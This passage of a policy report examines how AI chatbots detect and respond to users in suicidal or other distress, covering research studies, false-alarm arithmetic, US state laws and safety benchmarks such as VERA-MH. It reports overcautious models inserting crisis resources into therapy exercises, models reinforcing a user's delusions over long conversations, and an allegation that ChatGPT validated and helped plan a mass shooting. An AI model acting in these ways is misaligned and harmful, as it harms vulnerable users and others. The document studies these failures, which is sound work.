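Other limits matter more for setting a standard. The researchers tested the models through an API, the connection that software developers use, with no system prompt and with reasoning turned off. Consumer apps add system prompts, classifiers and memory, so the results describe the models' own judgement and not the finished products. The conversations are short, in English, and in one person's voice. The user's messages are scripted and never answer the model, so even a good question from the chatbot gets an unrelated reply. The judge was a Claude model and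 might have favoured the two Claude models tested, although its scores agreed closely with those of a researcher who checked 80 replies.

The scoring also does not penalise overreaction. A reply passes if it is at least as strong as the support workers expected, so a chatbot that interrupted every conversation to urge the user to see a doctor would score 100%. Peart and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend adding conversations in which mild remarks, taken together, do not indicate distress. Until someone runs that test, the table shows which models respond to distress but not which can distinguish it from an ordinary bad week.

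### Escalating and very long conversations

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, rather than the bare models, in July and August 2026. They wrote eight five-message sequences that rise from vague distress to acute suicide risk. Three experts set the latest point by which a chatbot should direct the user to real-world help. The chatbots met that deadline in 10 of 24 cases when they saw each message alone, and in 12 of 24 when the messages came in a normal conversation. When the researchers combined the messages so far into one prompt and told the chatbots to consider all of them, the figure rose to 21 of 24.

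Results varied widely between the products behind this average. ChatGPT did slightly better in normal conversation than with the combined prompt, while Doubao did 87.5 percentage points worse. These figures are rough, with only eight sequences per product, but they show that a chatbot can handle a gradual disclosure. ChatGPT's result also looks better than GPT-5.5's in the Oxford study, but Liu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inside the app, and their sequences end in acute danger, which the Oxford scripts never reach.

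The combined prompt is a crude version of a classifier that reads the whole conversation, and it produced more false positives. Liu and colleagues included four sequences in which the user was in severe distress but not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 12% of replies to single messages and 22% of replies to combined ones. The control sample is small, at 60 replies per format, but one would expect false positives to rise, because a more sensitive detector flags more people who are not at risk as well as more who are.

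Language models gradually become less accurate at detecting suicidal ideation in much longer conversations. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 49 models and eight clinicians could identify suicidal statements among 400 statements inserted at various depths in therapy transcripts. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true cases and penalises false alarms. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and 200 turns in, while scores declined with depth in every family of models. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss in therapy transcripts.

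The difference between that result and the Oxford one makes sense given the models' tasks. Kalinich and colleagues told the models to look for suicidal ideation, whereas the Oxford models were asked to plan a weekend. Li and colleagues' advance warning also helped. Today's models can evidently recognise a good deal of distress when told to look for it, which is an argument for a separate process with only that task.

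How a long conversation affects a model's handling of delusions depends heavily on the model. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher had played a user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Another chatbot had written the earlier replies, which encouraged the belief, and each model continued as if the replies were its own. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly, sometimes taking responsibility for the earlier replies. A long history gives a model more evidence that something is wrong but also more bad examples to follow, and single-message tests miss both effects.

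### What a trigger of expressed suicidal ideation leaves out

California's and New York's laws require a response when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, but no user in the Oxford scenarios does so. The depressed user mentions sleep, appetite and friends, the user with signs of psychosis feels watched, and the abused user says that her boyfriend checks her phone. A companion chatbot could ignore these signs and just provide an itinerary without breaking either law. It would comply even if it missed the support workers' standard 97% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did when the cues were dispersed.

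It is less clear whether the law covers implicit suicidal cues. SB 243 does not define suicidal ideation, so a family's lawyer could argue that someone who wrote an apparent farewell had expressed it. The operator could reply that nobody could have been sure. The PAUSE Act refers to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm. This covers more indirect language, but it would not cover five separate remarks if none of them indicated that intent on its own.

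There are reasonable arguments for requiring a crisis referral only when a user expresses suicidal ideation. An operator can train staff and software to recognise such an expression, and an inspector can check afterwards whether one occurred. A duty to notice "distress" would cover most people at some point in a year, and a company that feared liability might respond by adding a helpline number to everything. A legislature could avoid that by keeping the narrow trigger for referrals and adding a process standard that requires operators to assess the conversation as a whole. Companies would then have to look for patterns, but missing one would not automatically be a violation.

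### Rare events and false alarms

Whatever the trigger, most users on a given day are not in crisis, and this makes even an accurate detector wrong surprisingly often. Two numbers describe a detector. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how common the risk is among all users:

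correct share = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a chatbot with one billion weekly users would have 1.5 million who show these signs and 998.5 million who do not. The error rates below are assumed for illustration.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | Users wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
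|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1.43 million | 75,000 | 9.99 million | 12% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 1.43 million | 75,000 | 1.00 million | 59% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 1.43 million | 75,000 | 0.10 million | 93% |

In the first row, only about one flag in eight is correct, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not at risk. In the second row, nearly six flags in ten are correct. The table makes the stricter detectors look better than they would be in practice, because it holds sensitivity at 95%. An operator that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms will usually miss more people who are at risk.

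Scoring single messages makes a larger share of flags false. Only about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Star (2025). With the error rates in the first row, about one in 22 flagged messages would be flagged correctly. Errors also accumulate across messages. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a user who sent 100 of them in a week would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, errors cluster on people who discuss dark subjects, so the novelist with the suicidal character would be falsely flagged far more often than most users.

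The first row does not describe ChatGPT. A detector that performed that way would flag about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the share that OpenAI reported. Either OpenAI's system has a specificity well above 99% for explicit statements, or the company corrected its estimate for false alarms. False alarms were more common with implicit cues and patterns, occurring in 12% to 22% of replies in Liu and colleagues' distressed but non-suicidal sequences. Those conversations were deliberately difficult, but they resemble the ones in which a detector's accuracy matters most.

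The number of flagged users limits human review most. If a reviewer needed five minutes per flagged user, reviewing everyone in the first row would require about 24,000 full-time staff working 40 hours a week, and everyone in the second about 5,000. Either is conceivable for a very large company, but not for a small operator with the same rate of flags per user and less revenue per user.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. Many people wrongly flagged as suicidal will be unhappy anyway and may be glad of a helpline number. But even mild interruptions can do harm. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. The models tended to calm the patient down or insert crisis resources, which defeats the purpose of the exercise. At the highest level of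 distress, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Most chatbot users aren't doing exposure therapy, but the finding suggests that chatbots shouldn't treat every sign of pain as an emergency. A clumsy response can also drive away people who are at risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that users may feel dismissed and less inclined to seek help if a chatbot withdraws from the conversation when suicide risk appears.

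### The limits of clinical prediction

Expecting chatbots to foresee suicides would be unfair, because clinicians can't do so reliably either. *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services* (2018), by the University of Manchester's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, reports that in a single year 1,538 people died by suicide within 12 months of contact with UK mental health services. Clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their final appointment.

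The 88% figure shows that a low-risk rating is a poor reason to withhold help, but it doesn't measure how accurate clinicians are overall. It covers only people who died, so it leaves out the far larger number of patients whom clinicians rated as low risk and who lived. It would also leave out any patients rated as high risk whose deaths clinicians prevented.

Questionnaires and scoring tools predict suicide poorly. A review cited by NCISH put their pooled predictive value at 5%, meaning that five of every 100 people rated as high risk went on to die by suicide. National guidelines in the UK advise against using such tools to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Yet NCISH found that 95% of the main tools used in 85 mental health services were meant to predict behaviour. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, has since urged organisations to stop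 asking for evidence of tools that sort people into high, medium and low risk.

A minimum standard can reasonably require a chatbot to recognise what a user has disclosed, but not to predict who will die. OpenAI's 0.15% figure, for example, counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, which a tester can check against the transcript without knowing what happened to anyone afterwards. An operator that gave each user a risk score and offered help only above a cut-off would be using the approach that UK health bodies are trying to abandon.

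For cases in between, NCISH advises clinical staff to be comfortable asking patients about suicidal thoughts. In the normal conversations in Liu and colleagues' study, the chatbots asked a direct question in 27 of the 48 replies where one was clinically called for.

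## What the product must do once distress is detected

When a chatbot detects that a user may be suicidal, its operator can respond in many ways, from sending a kind reply to calling the police. Stronger responses need more certainty because they do more harm to people who are not at risk. A helpline number wastes a few seconds of their time, but a police visit can frighten or injure them.

| Response | Certainty needed | Harm if the user is not at risk |
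|---|---|---|
| Caring reply | Very little | Mild awkwardness |
| Signposting | A reasonable suspicion | Brief annoyance, which grows with repetition |
| Direct question about suicide | A reasonable suspicion | Surprise, sometimes offence |
| Interrupting the task | Clear signs of distress | Lost work, or a spoiled therapy exercise |
| One-tap helpline connection | Stated suicidal thoughts | Little, because the user decides whether to call |
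| Pausing the session | Stated intent, in a chat that seems to be making things worse | Loss of the conversation, perhaps late at night |
| Human review | Stated intent | A stranger reads private messages |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Credible and imminent danger | Exposure, conflict or violence at home |
| Call to emergency services | Imminent danger to life, confirmed by a person | A police visit, with possible force or detention |

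Statutes set thresholds for only a few of these responses, so most of the middle column is a judgment about what would be reasonable.

### Kind replies, referrals and direct questions

A product should obviously respond to distress with care, but a caring reply is weak evidence that the product is safe. In the therapy simulations by Suhas and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 acknowledged the patient's distress every time at the highest level of risk, but was among the models that scored poorly there for therapeutic appropriateness. An inspector who scored only empathy would pass almost any chatbot. A reply can also be too warm. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Inviting a 14-year-old to come back whenever she feels low might breach that rule, but asking which adult she could tell would not.

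Laws most often require the product to refer the user to outside help. California's SB 243 includes this duty, but its reach is uncertain. In *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the PAUSE Act, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interprets SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. The final text of Oregon's law, from the Oregon Legislative Assembly, is more specific and requires the companion to give contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the companion may offer an accredited youth line instead. Washington's protocols must cover eating disorders as well as suicidal ideation, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

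The case for these duties rests more on the small burden they impose than on proof that they work. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but also that search engine referrals do little to get people to call. Few people follow up a referral that isn't tailored to their situation. The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a crisis, and 28 of them had never tried a helpline. A third had turned to a chatbot because they feared that other people would judge them, a fear that a phone number does not address.

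A chatbot might do better than a search engine because it can discuss why someone doesn't want to call, suggest texting instead, or help the person write to a friend. Many of the survey's respondents said they had taken a positive step, such as seeking support from people they knew, after talking to a chatbot. But the survey had no comparison group, and its respondents were mostly satisfied users, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused those steps. Repeating referrals is unlikely to be enough on its own. Adam Raine died despite receiving more than 100 of them, by OpenAI's count.

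More effective referrals would also create more work for helplines, whose staff are often overworked volunteers, as Ajmani and colleagues note. The less accurate detector in the previous section's illustration would flag about 11.4 million users a week. If 1% of them called, helplines around the world would receive about 114,000 extra calls a week, many from people flagged by mistake. At least one service wants the referrals anyway. Lines for Life, which runs Oregon's YouthLine, championed the state's law, according to its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. Its support does not show that it could handle the demand, and legislatures that make referral compulsory should expect to help fund the helplines.

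Neither California nor Oregon law requires a chatbot to ask users directly about suicide, although NCISH advises clinicians to be comfortable doing so. Asking is valuable because the user's answer can replace the operator's guess before the operator does anything more intrusive. For example, a widower who writes that he wants to be with his wife again can say whether he is grieving or thinking of ending his life.

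Some legal wording may discourage the question. Adam's Law requires operators to prevent most companions from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. AB 1988, which would have enacted the PAUSE Act, would have barred operators from giving users any assessment of their risk during a pause. Neither text forbids a plain question, but a cautious lawyer might advise against one. A legislature that wants chatbots to ask should therefore say so in the statute.

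### When interruption does harm

Interrupting the user's task is the first response that can do serious harm. The most detailed evidence comes from Suhas and colleagues' simulations of exposure therapy. The LLM judges flagged 274 cases in which a model mentioned a crisis line or emergency services during an exercise that didn't call for it. In 49 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated the memory the patient was revisiting as a present emergency. It told one patient, who was recalling a hostage-taking, to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

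The researchers' results suggest that this behaviour is avoidable, although they blame safety training for it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of the 274 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only two. Both are commercial models with safety training, so the training evidently need not produce the behaviour.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers took 29 routine exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy and added distress language, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm, to the patient's opening statement. They told the models to offer crisis resources only if the patient expressed imminent danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often completed the exercise and then added a check on the patient's safety, which lowered its score. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite added no such check, and the researchers call them robust. But California's SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis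 service when a user of a companion chatbot makes such a statement, so a model could score well on this test and still violate the law.

The study provides little evidence about how a chatbot should respond to an ordinary user in crisis, because it cast the models as therapists, used no human judges, and included only six exposure scenarios with an imminent risk. It does support different rules for a supervised therapy product, where a clinician has planned the distress and knows the patient. A general-purpose assistant has no clinician, and its operator can seldom tell whether a user is doing a therapy exercise or is in danger.

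### Oregon's interruption rule

A bill introduced in Oregon's Legislative Assembly in early 2026 would have required operators to "immediately interrupt a conversation" that contained suicidal ideation or intent. The Senate's amended text of 16 February replaced this with a duty to keep repeating the referral until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. After a further amendment, the final law requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the companion should intervene further if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

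*Oregon SB 1546*, an article on the law firm Baker Botts's website, seems to describe the bill as introduced rather than the final law. It says that operators must interrupt the conversation to deliver crisis referrals, and it mentions hourly reminders for minors and annual reports to the Oregon Health Authority. The final law instead requires reminders every three hours and reports on a public website. An operator that followed the article could build a system that cuts people off when the law calls for it to keep helping them.

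The final wording is better than either earlier version. Immediate interruption would have penalised users for disclosing suicidal thoughts, and endless repetition would have required the chatbot to keep giving advice the user had already ignored. But the new wording relies on "clinical best practices", which are still unsettled for chatbots, so two operators could consult different clinicians, adopt opposite protocols and both claim to comply. That may be tolerable while the evidence is so thin, since a fixed script would be hard to correct if it proved harmful.

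### California's proposed pause

AB 1988 would have taken the opposite approach by requiring the chatbot to stop responding. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the amended bill, which as introduced required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a crisis expression after a first supportive response. An amendment on 14 April replaced this with a pause lasting until a person had reviewed the case.

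Under the amended bill, a chatbot would respond to a user's first credible crisis expression by acknowledging the distress, encouraging the user to seek human support and displaying the 988 contact details. It would also warn that a second such expression within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. If that happened, the chatbot would stop generating replies and show another message about 988. A human moderator would then read the statements in context and decide what to do under the operator's published policy. The options could include ending the suspension, closing the account, or notifying a contact or the authorities. The same procedure would apply to threats against other people.

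Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, the bill's author, argued that companion chatbots are not therapists and that a pause would direct people towards professionals who could save their lives. According to the bill's findings, suicidal moments often involve rumination rather than fixed intent, and timed pauses can reduce impulsivity. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill, and staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting it.

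The research described in the findings fits the first version of the bill better than the amended one, because a 20-minute pause is timed, while the amended bill set no deadline for the moderator. It also didn't require the moderator to have clinical training. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3am, when a small operator may have nobody on duty. A user could be locked out overnight, when other help is hardest to find.

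The warning also tells a distressed person that speaking openly again will end the conversation, so somebody who values the conversation may say less. The bill would have forbidden operators to describe the pause as a punishment, but many users would still experience it as one. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* raised a similar concern that users feel dismissed when a chatbot withdraws. And if a classifier twice mistook the novelist's chapter for her own thoughts, she would have to wait for a stranger to read it before continuing.

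A pause makes most sense when the conversation is doing harm. If a companion chatbot is encouraging a user's despair, as several families allege, stopping it quickly may matter more than anything else. But if the chatbot is responding calmly and the user has nobody else awake to talk to, a pause removes their only support. Re-routing the conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI does in some cases, could stop a harmful chatbot without leaving the user alone. A rule could require re-routing first and reserve the pause for cases where no safe model is available.

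CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, raised other objections. It warned that the definition could catch speech that indicates no crisis, that human review would expose private conversations, and that compulsory wording would stop operators from following new clinical advice. The first two objections are sound, although the bill required operators to consider context as well as keywords. The third is weaker because most of the compulsory content was general encouragement to seek human help, which clinicians are unlikely to stop giving. CCIA also asked legislators to focus on safety outcomes instead of procedures, which is notable for an industry group because an outcome standard could be much harder to meet.

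The bill did not become law. It passed two Assembly policy committees by votes of 14–0 and 16–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026), and reached the Senate on 21 May. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that three Senate committee hearings were then called off at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. The legislative session has since ended, so reviving the idea will probably require a new bill.

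### The crisis clauses of Adam's Law

Adam's Law lets the conversation continue and focuses on connecting a child to someone who can help. Its crisis clauses take effect on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use the product or choose to give every user the child protections. The text reproduced by CalMatters requires these operators to have a documented crisis response protocol that includes a timely and clear in-product referral to a crisis service.

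The protocol must also cover emergencies. If the operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is connected to the parent's and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child;
- give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, through the product or the child's device.

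An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child that it is doing so. The operator must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that it may notify a parent about signs of danger.

Parental notice is therefore optional at this stage. An operator that provides the helpline connection has met the emergency requirement, even if it tells no parent. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors, gives a different impression by listing "provisions requiring notice to a parent" if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

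Most operators will probably rely on the helpline connection. They need to build it for children without a linked parent, and can then offer it to every child. They also avoid having to judge whether a parent is dangerous. An operator might still choose to contact parents as well if it feared that a bereaved family would sue because nobody had called them. Adam's Law does not displace duties under other laws, so complying with it would not necessarily defeat such a claim.

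The emergency duty begins when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, but the statute sets no method or deadline for that determination. A company that sets a very high bar will rarely have to provide an emergency response. The ordinary referral would still apply, but a child who needed a direct connection could receive only a phone number.

A separate section applies when an operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" what the child and the companion wrote to each other. The operator must then notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can, unless it has already done so under the emergency clause. It must also keep the relevant conversations. Connecting the child to a helpline does not satisfy the duty to notify, which applies even without a linked account.

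The phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It may refer to how the operator learns of the harm, in which case a child who tells the chatbot that she seriously hurt herself last night would trigger the duty. Or it may refer to what caused the harm, in which case the operator would have to accept that its product contributed. The first reading is more sensible because few companies would admit that, but the wording is open to dispute.

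Together, the two sections let the operator decide whether to notify parents when notice might prevent harm, but require notice once harm has occurred. The reason for this seemingly backwards arrangement is that predictions of self-harm are often wrong, whereas a child's report of it is much more reliable, and an injured child may need an adult to arrange medical care. A stronger objection is that the later duty has no exception for dangerous parents. If the girl has also said that her father hits her, the emergency clause would stop the operator from choosing to notify him if that risked serious harm. The later section limits the duty only with the words "if practicable", though the operator could notify her other parent, if she has one. California could fix this by repeating the exception and allowing notice to another responsible adult.

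### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

Some operators already send alerts. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. If the company's systems detect possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be mistaken but said it preferred acting to staying silent. The number of alerts alone would be a poor measure of success because it leaves out how many were correct and what the parents did next.

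The argument for alerts is that parents can do things a helpline cannot, such as sit with a child through the night, make the home safer and take the child to a doctor. They also often know whether a remark is out of character. For many families, a mistaken alert would lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

The mistake would do more harm in other families. A teenager may be in distress because of a parent's violence, or because she fears how her parents will react to her sexuality. Adam's Law allows for the danger of a violent parent before harm occurs, but the operator has to recognise it from the conversation. The Oxford tests by Peart and colleagues, whose scenarios included an abusive partner, suggest that many models respond too weakly to signs of abuse. The statute does not specify what a notice must contain, so an operator could protect some of the child's secrets, with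 little drawback, by telling a parent that it is worried about the child's safety without revealing what the child wrote.

Alerts may also discourage users from disclosing distress. A third of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey used a chatbot because they feared human judgement, and these people have the most to lose if the chatbot might tell someone. The survey covered only adults, but teenagers probably care no less about what their parents know. Adam's Law is right to require operators to disclose in advance that alerts may be sent, because a child who learned only after an alert that the chatbot was not private would have good reason to distrust the next source of help. Operators can reduce the deterrent by reserving alerts for imminent danger and saying plainly that ordinary sadness will not trigger one.

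Adults have no parent to notify by default. In August 2025 OpenAI raised the possibility of letting users save emergency contacts and message or call them with one click. This respects the user's choice, and a friend may be easier to face than a stranger on a helpline. But the saved contact may no longer be the right person when the user is in distress. Two fifths of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship, and one said her boyfriend was both her only support and the person she was having problems with. Alerting him might have made things worse. If there is time, the chatbot should ask the user whom to contact and use the saved contact only as a fallback.

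### Human reviewers and the police

A person should review the software's finding before the operator contacts anyone outside the conversation. OpenAI's published policy, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that staff may review flagged content, but the measures it then lists, such as warnings and account restrictions, are designed for people who break the rules. A suicidal user may technically be breaking them, since OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for suicide or self-harm, but closing that user's account would remove a source of support without bringing help.

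Closing an account can also fail to protect other people. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old Canadian user after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent ideas and helped her plan the attack. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had opened another account.

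A standard for reporting users to the police has to work for every account that looks similar beforehand, even if the need to call seems obvious in hindsight. Most people who write about violence never commit any. If operators reported everyone who wrote about violence, officers would spend much of their time on novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, and some of those visits would go badly. Reporting only users who named a target and a date would miss people with vaguer plans. Choosing sensibly between these thresholds requires knowing how many accounts each would catch, and operators are best placed to count them.

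A partial model is the duty California has recognised since the *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976, which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because a potential victim has not agreed to bear the risk and cannot guard against a threat that only the operator has seen. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while a moderator may have only a transcript and an email address. This is a reason to limit the operator's duty to specific and imminent threats and to have a trained person make the decision.

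In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might notify law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Some families think this policy gives privacy too much weight. Mathias Habib's family complains that ChatGPT did not alert emergency services. The committee also describes the lawsuit over a 26-year-old man in Florida. He allegedly told ChatGPT that his preparations for suicide were complete, and nobody called the authorities. Privacy is a weak reason to do nothing when a person has said that he is about to die and has stopped replying.

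Automatically referring users to the police would be a mistake. Many flagged users would not be suicidal, and officers might visit them without knowing what they had written. Even when a user is suicidal, a referral can lead to police use of force or an unwanted hospital stay, and people who hear of such cases may stop confiding in anyone. The operator also may not know where the user is.

For most suicidal users, a direct connection to a crisis line is a better route to emergency help than having the operator call emergency services. A counsellor can talk to the person, judge how immediate the danger is and agree on a plan, and 988 counsellors can involve emergency services if a life is at immediate risk. The operator would need to call emergency services itself only when the danger is imminent and the user cannot or will not connect to the crisis line.

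## Testing before release

A crisis response protocol that seems sound as written can still fail in conversation. An operator that relies on public use to find these failures will learn of them from people in distress. A legislature can instead require operators to provide evidence of safety before release.

The least demanding requirement is a risk assessment, in which the operator records what could go wrong and what it has done in response. A law can go further and prescribe tests that produce comparable figures, or require a review of the evidence by people with no stake in the launch. It can also forbid release until a regulator approves the product, as governments do with new medicines.

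Requiring permission before release is the surest way to stop a dangerous product, but it needs a regulator able to examine every release and some agreement on what counts as safe. It can also delay improvements, because chatbots change far more often than medicines do. For example, a long approval process would have delayed OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, which was designed to respond better to people in distress. The lighter requirements avoid this delay, but they let the company decide whether its own results are good enough.

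### The risk assessment in Adam's Law

California chose a risk assessment. From 1 July 2027, section 21812(a) of Adam's Law will require one from operators that let children use their companion chatbots. They must complete it before they release a new chatbot or make a substantial modification, which is an update that materially changes how a chatbot works or performs. Under the text reproduced by CalMatters, the operator must:

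1. summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm";
2. cite the public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and the research that it consulted when it developed its evaluations;
3. describe any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks or, if it used only public ones, justify why it ran no others;
4. describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that it consulted about new methods;
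5. take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identified.

The covered harms are physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Psychological harm counts only if harm "to a reasonable child" is reasonably foreseeable. An operator might therefore argue that it need not test for harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer, such as a delusion that a chatbot reinforces in a teenager prone to psychosis. The argument would not work for suicide or self-harm, because the "reasonable child" condition does not apply to physical harms.

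The operator must cite the benchmarks it consulted but doesn't have to use any particular one, and it has to describe experts only if it consulted them. An operator that never tested for some harm could argue that the words "any evaluation" leave it with nothing to summarise, although a court might well find that its assessment was not "comprehensive", as the statute requires. The most useful clause is probably the one that makes operators justify relying on public benchmarks alone, because developers can train their models to do well on public tests.

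The statute sets no pass mark for the assessment. Suppose an operator finds that in 3% of test conversations, its companion chatbot discourages distressed children from talking to a parent, and extra training cuts the rate to 2%. If that training counts as reasonable mitigation, the operator may release the chatbot. The duty to mitigate also covers only the risks that the assessment identified, so testing less can reduce what an operator must fix. The operator does not have to publish the assessment or send it to the state before launch.

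An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor, which is closer to an outcome standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 version required the assessment to cover the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, and data from actual use. The final text has none of these requirements. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the bill's "overly prescriptive" obligations, but that doesn't establish why the legislature dropped these particular ones.

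A companion chatbot first released after 1 January 2029 will need an independent audit before launch, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor will report on whether the operator has followed the statute, not on whether the chatbot is safe enough. How well the assessment protects children therefore depends heavily on which tests operators choose.

### How VERA-MH works

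One of the best-documented public tests is VERA-MH, a free, automated test of how a chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's development at Spring Health, a mental health company, with clinicians and suicide prevention experts.

First, a language model plays the user, taking on one of 100 personas, each with an age, a history, a level of suicide risk and a tendency to disclose a lot or a little. Thirty personas are at high risk, thirty at medium risk and thirty at low risk, and ten with no risk serve as controls. The simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so conversations can vary. Early simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers now instruct them to write as the persona would and to end the conversation if it stops being useful. The developers recommend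 two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns each.

An LLM judge then scores each conversation against a rubric with five parts:

| Part of the rubric | What the chatbot should do | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notice signs of possible suicide risk | Ignoring them |
| Confirms risk | Ask a clear question about suicide or safety | Leaving an ambiguous remark unclarified |
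| Guides to human care | Point to crisis services, professionals and people the user knows | Giving no crisis contact when the user needs one |
| Supportive conversation | Show understanding without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Shaming the user |
| Follows AI boundaries | Be clear about its limits and avoid fuelling harm | Encouraging reliance on AI over human help |

The judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about specific failures, starting each part of the rubric with the most serious ones. The first failure it finds determines the rating for that part, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A chatbot earns "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure. The developer can therefore see which behaviour caused a bad rating.

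Finally, the program reports what share of conversations received each rating in each part of the rubric, which gives 20 figures and no overall score. This makes chatbots harder to rank but suits a minimum standard, because a regulator could limit the share of conversations rated as having high potential for harm and leave those rated suboptimal to good practice. Cost is a weak reason to skip the test, since Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that evaluating one chatbot costs about $220.

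An automated judge is useful only if clinicians would mostly agree with it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using an earlier, ten-persona version of the test and 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of Spring Health's clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and a GPT-4o judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

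The results were less reassuring for the worst replies. The AI judge caught 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm, depending on which model was used. The clinicians were also an imperfect reference, and when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

A search for harmful content would have missed another weakness in the conversations. In half of the 90, the GPT-4o judge gave the chatbot the worst rating for failing to check whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. It gave that rating for supplying dangerous information in only two.

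### DistressBench, K-Bench and DelusionEval

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using user messages that clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote in advance. Most conversations have three user messages, and nearly all the rest have one. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, which a language model drafted and a clinician revised and weighted by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of those criteria that its last reply meets. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians wrote them with the criteria in view.

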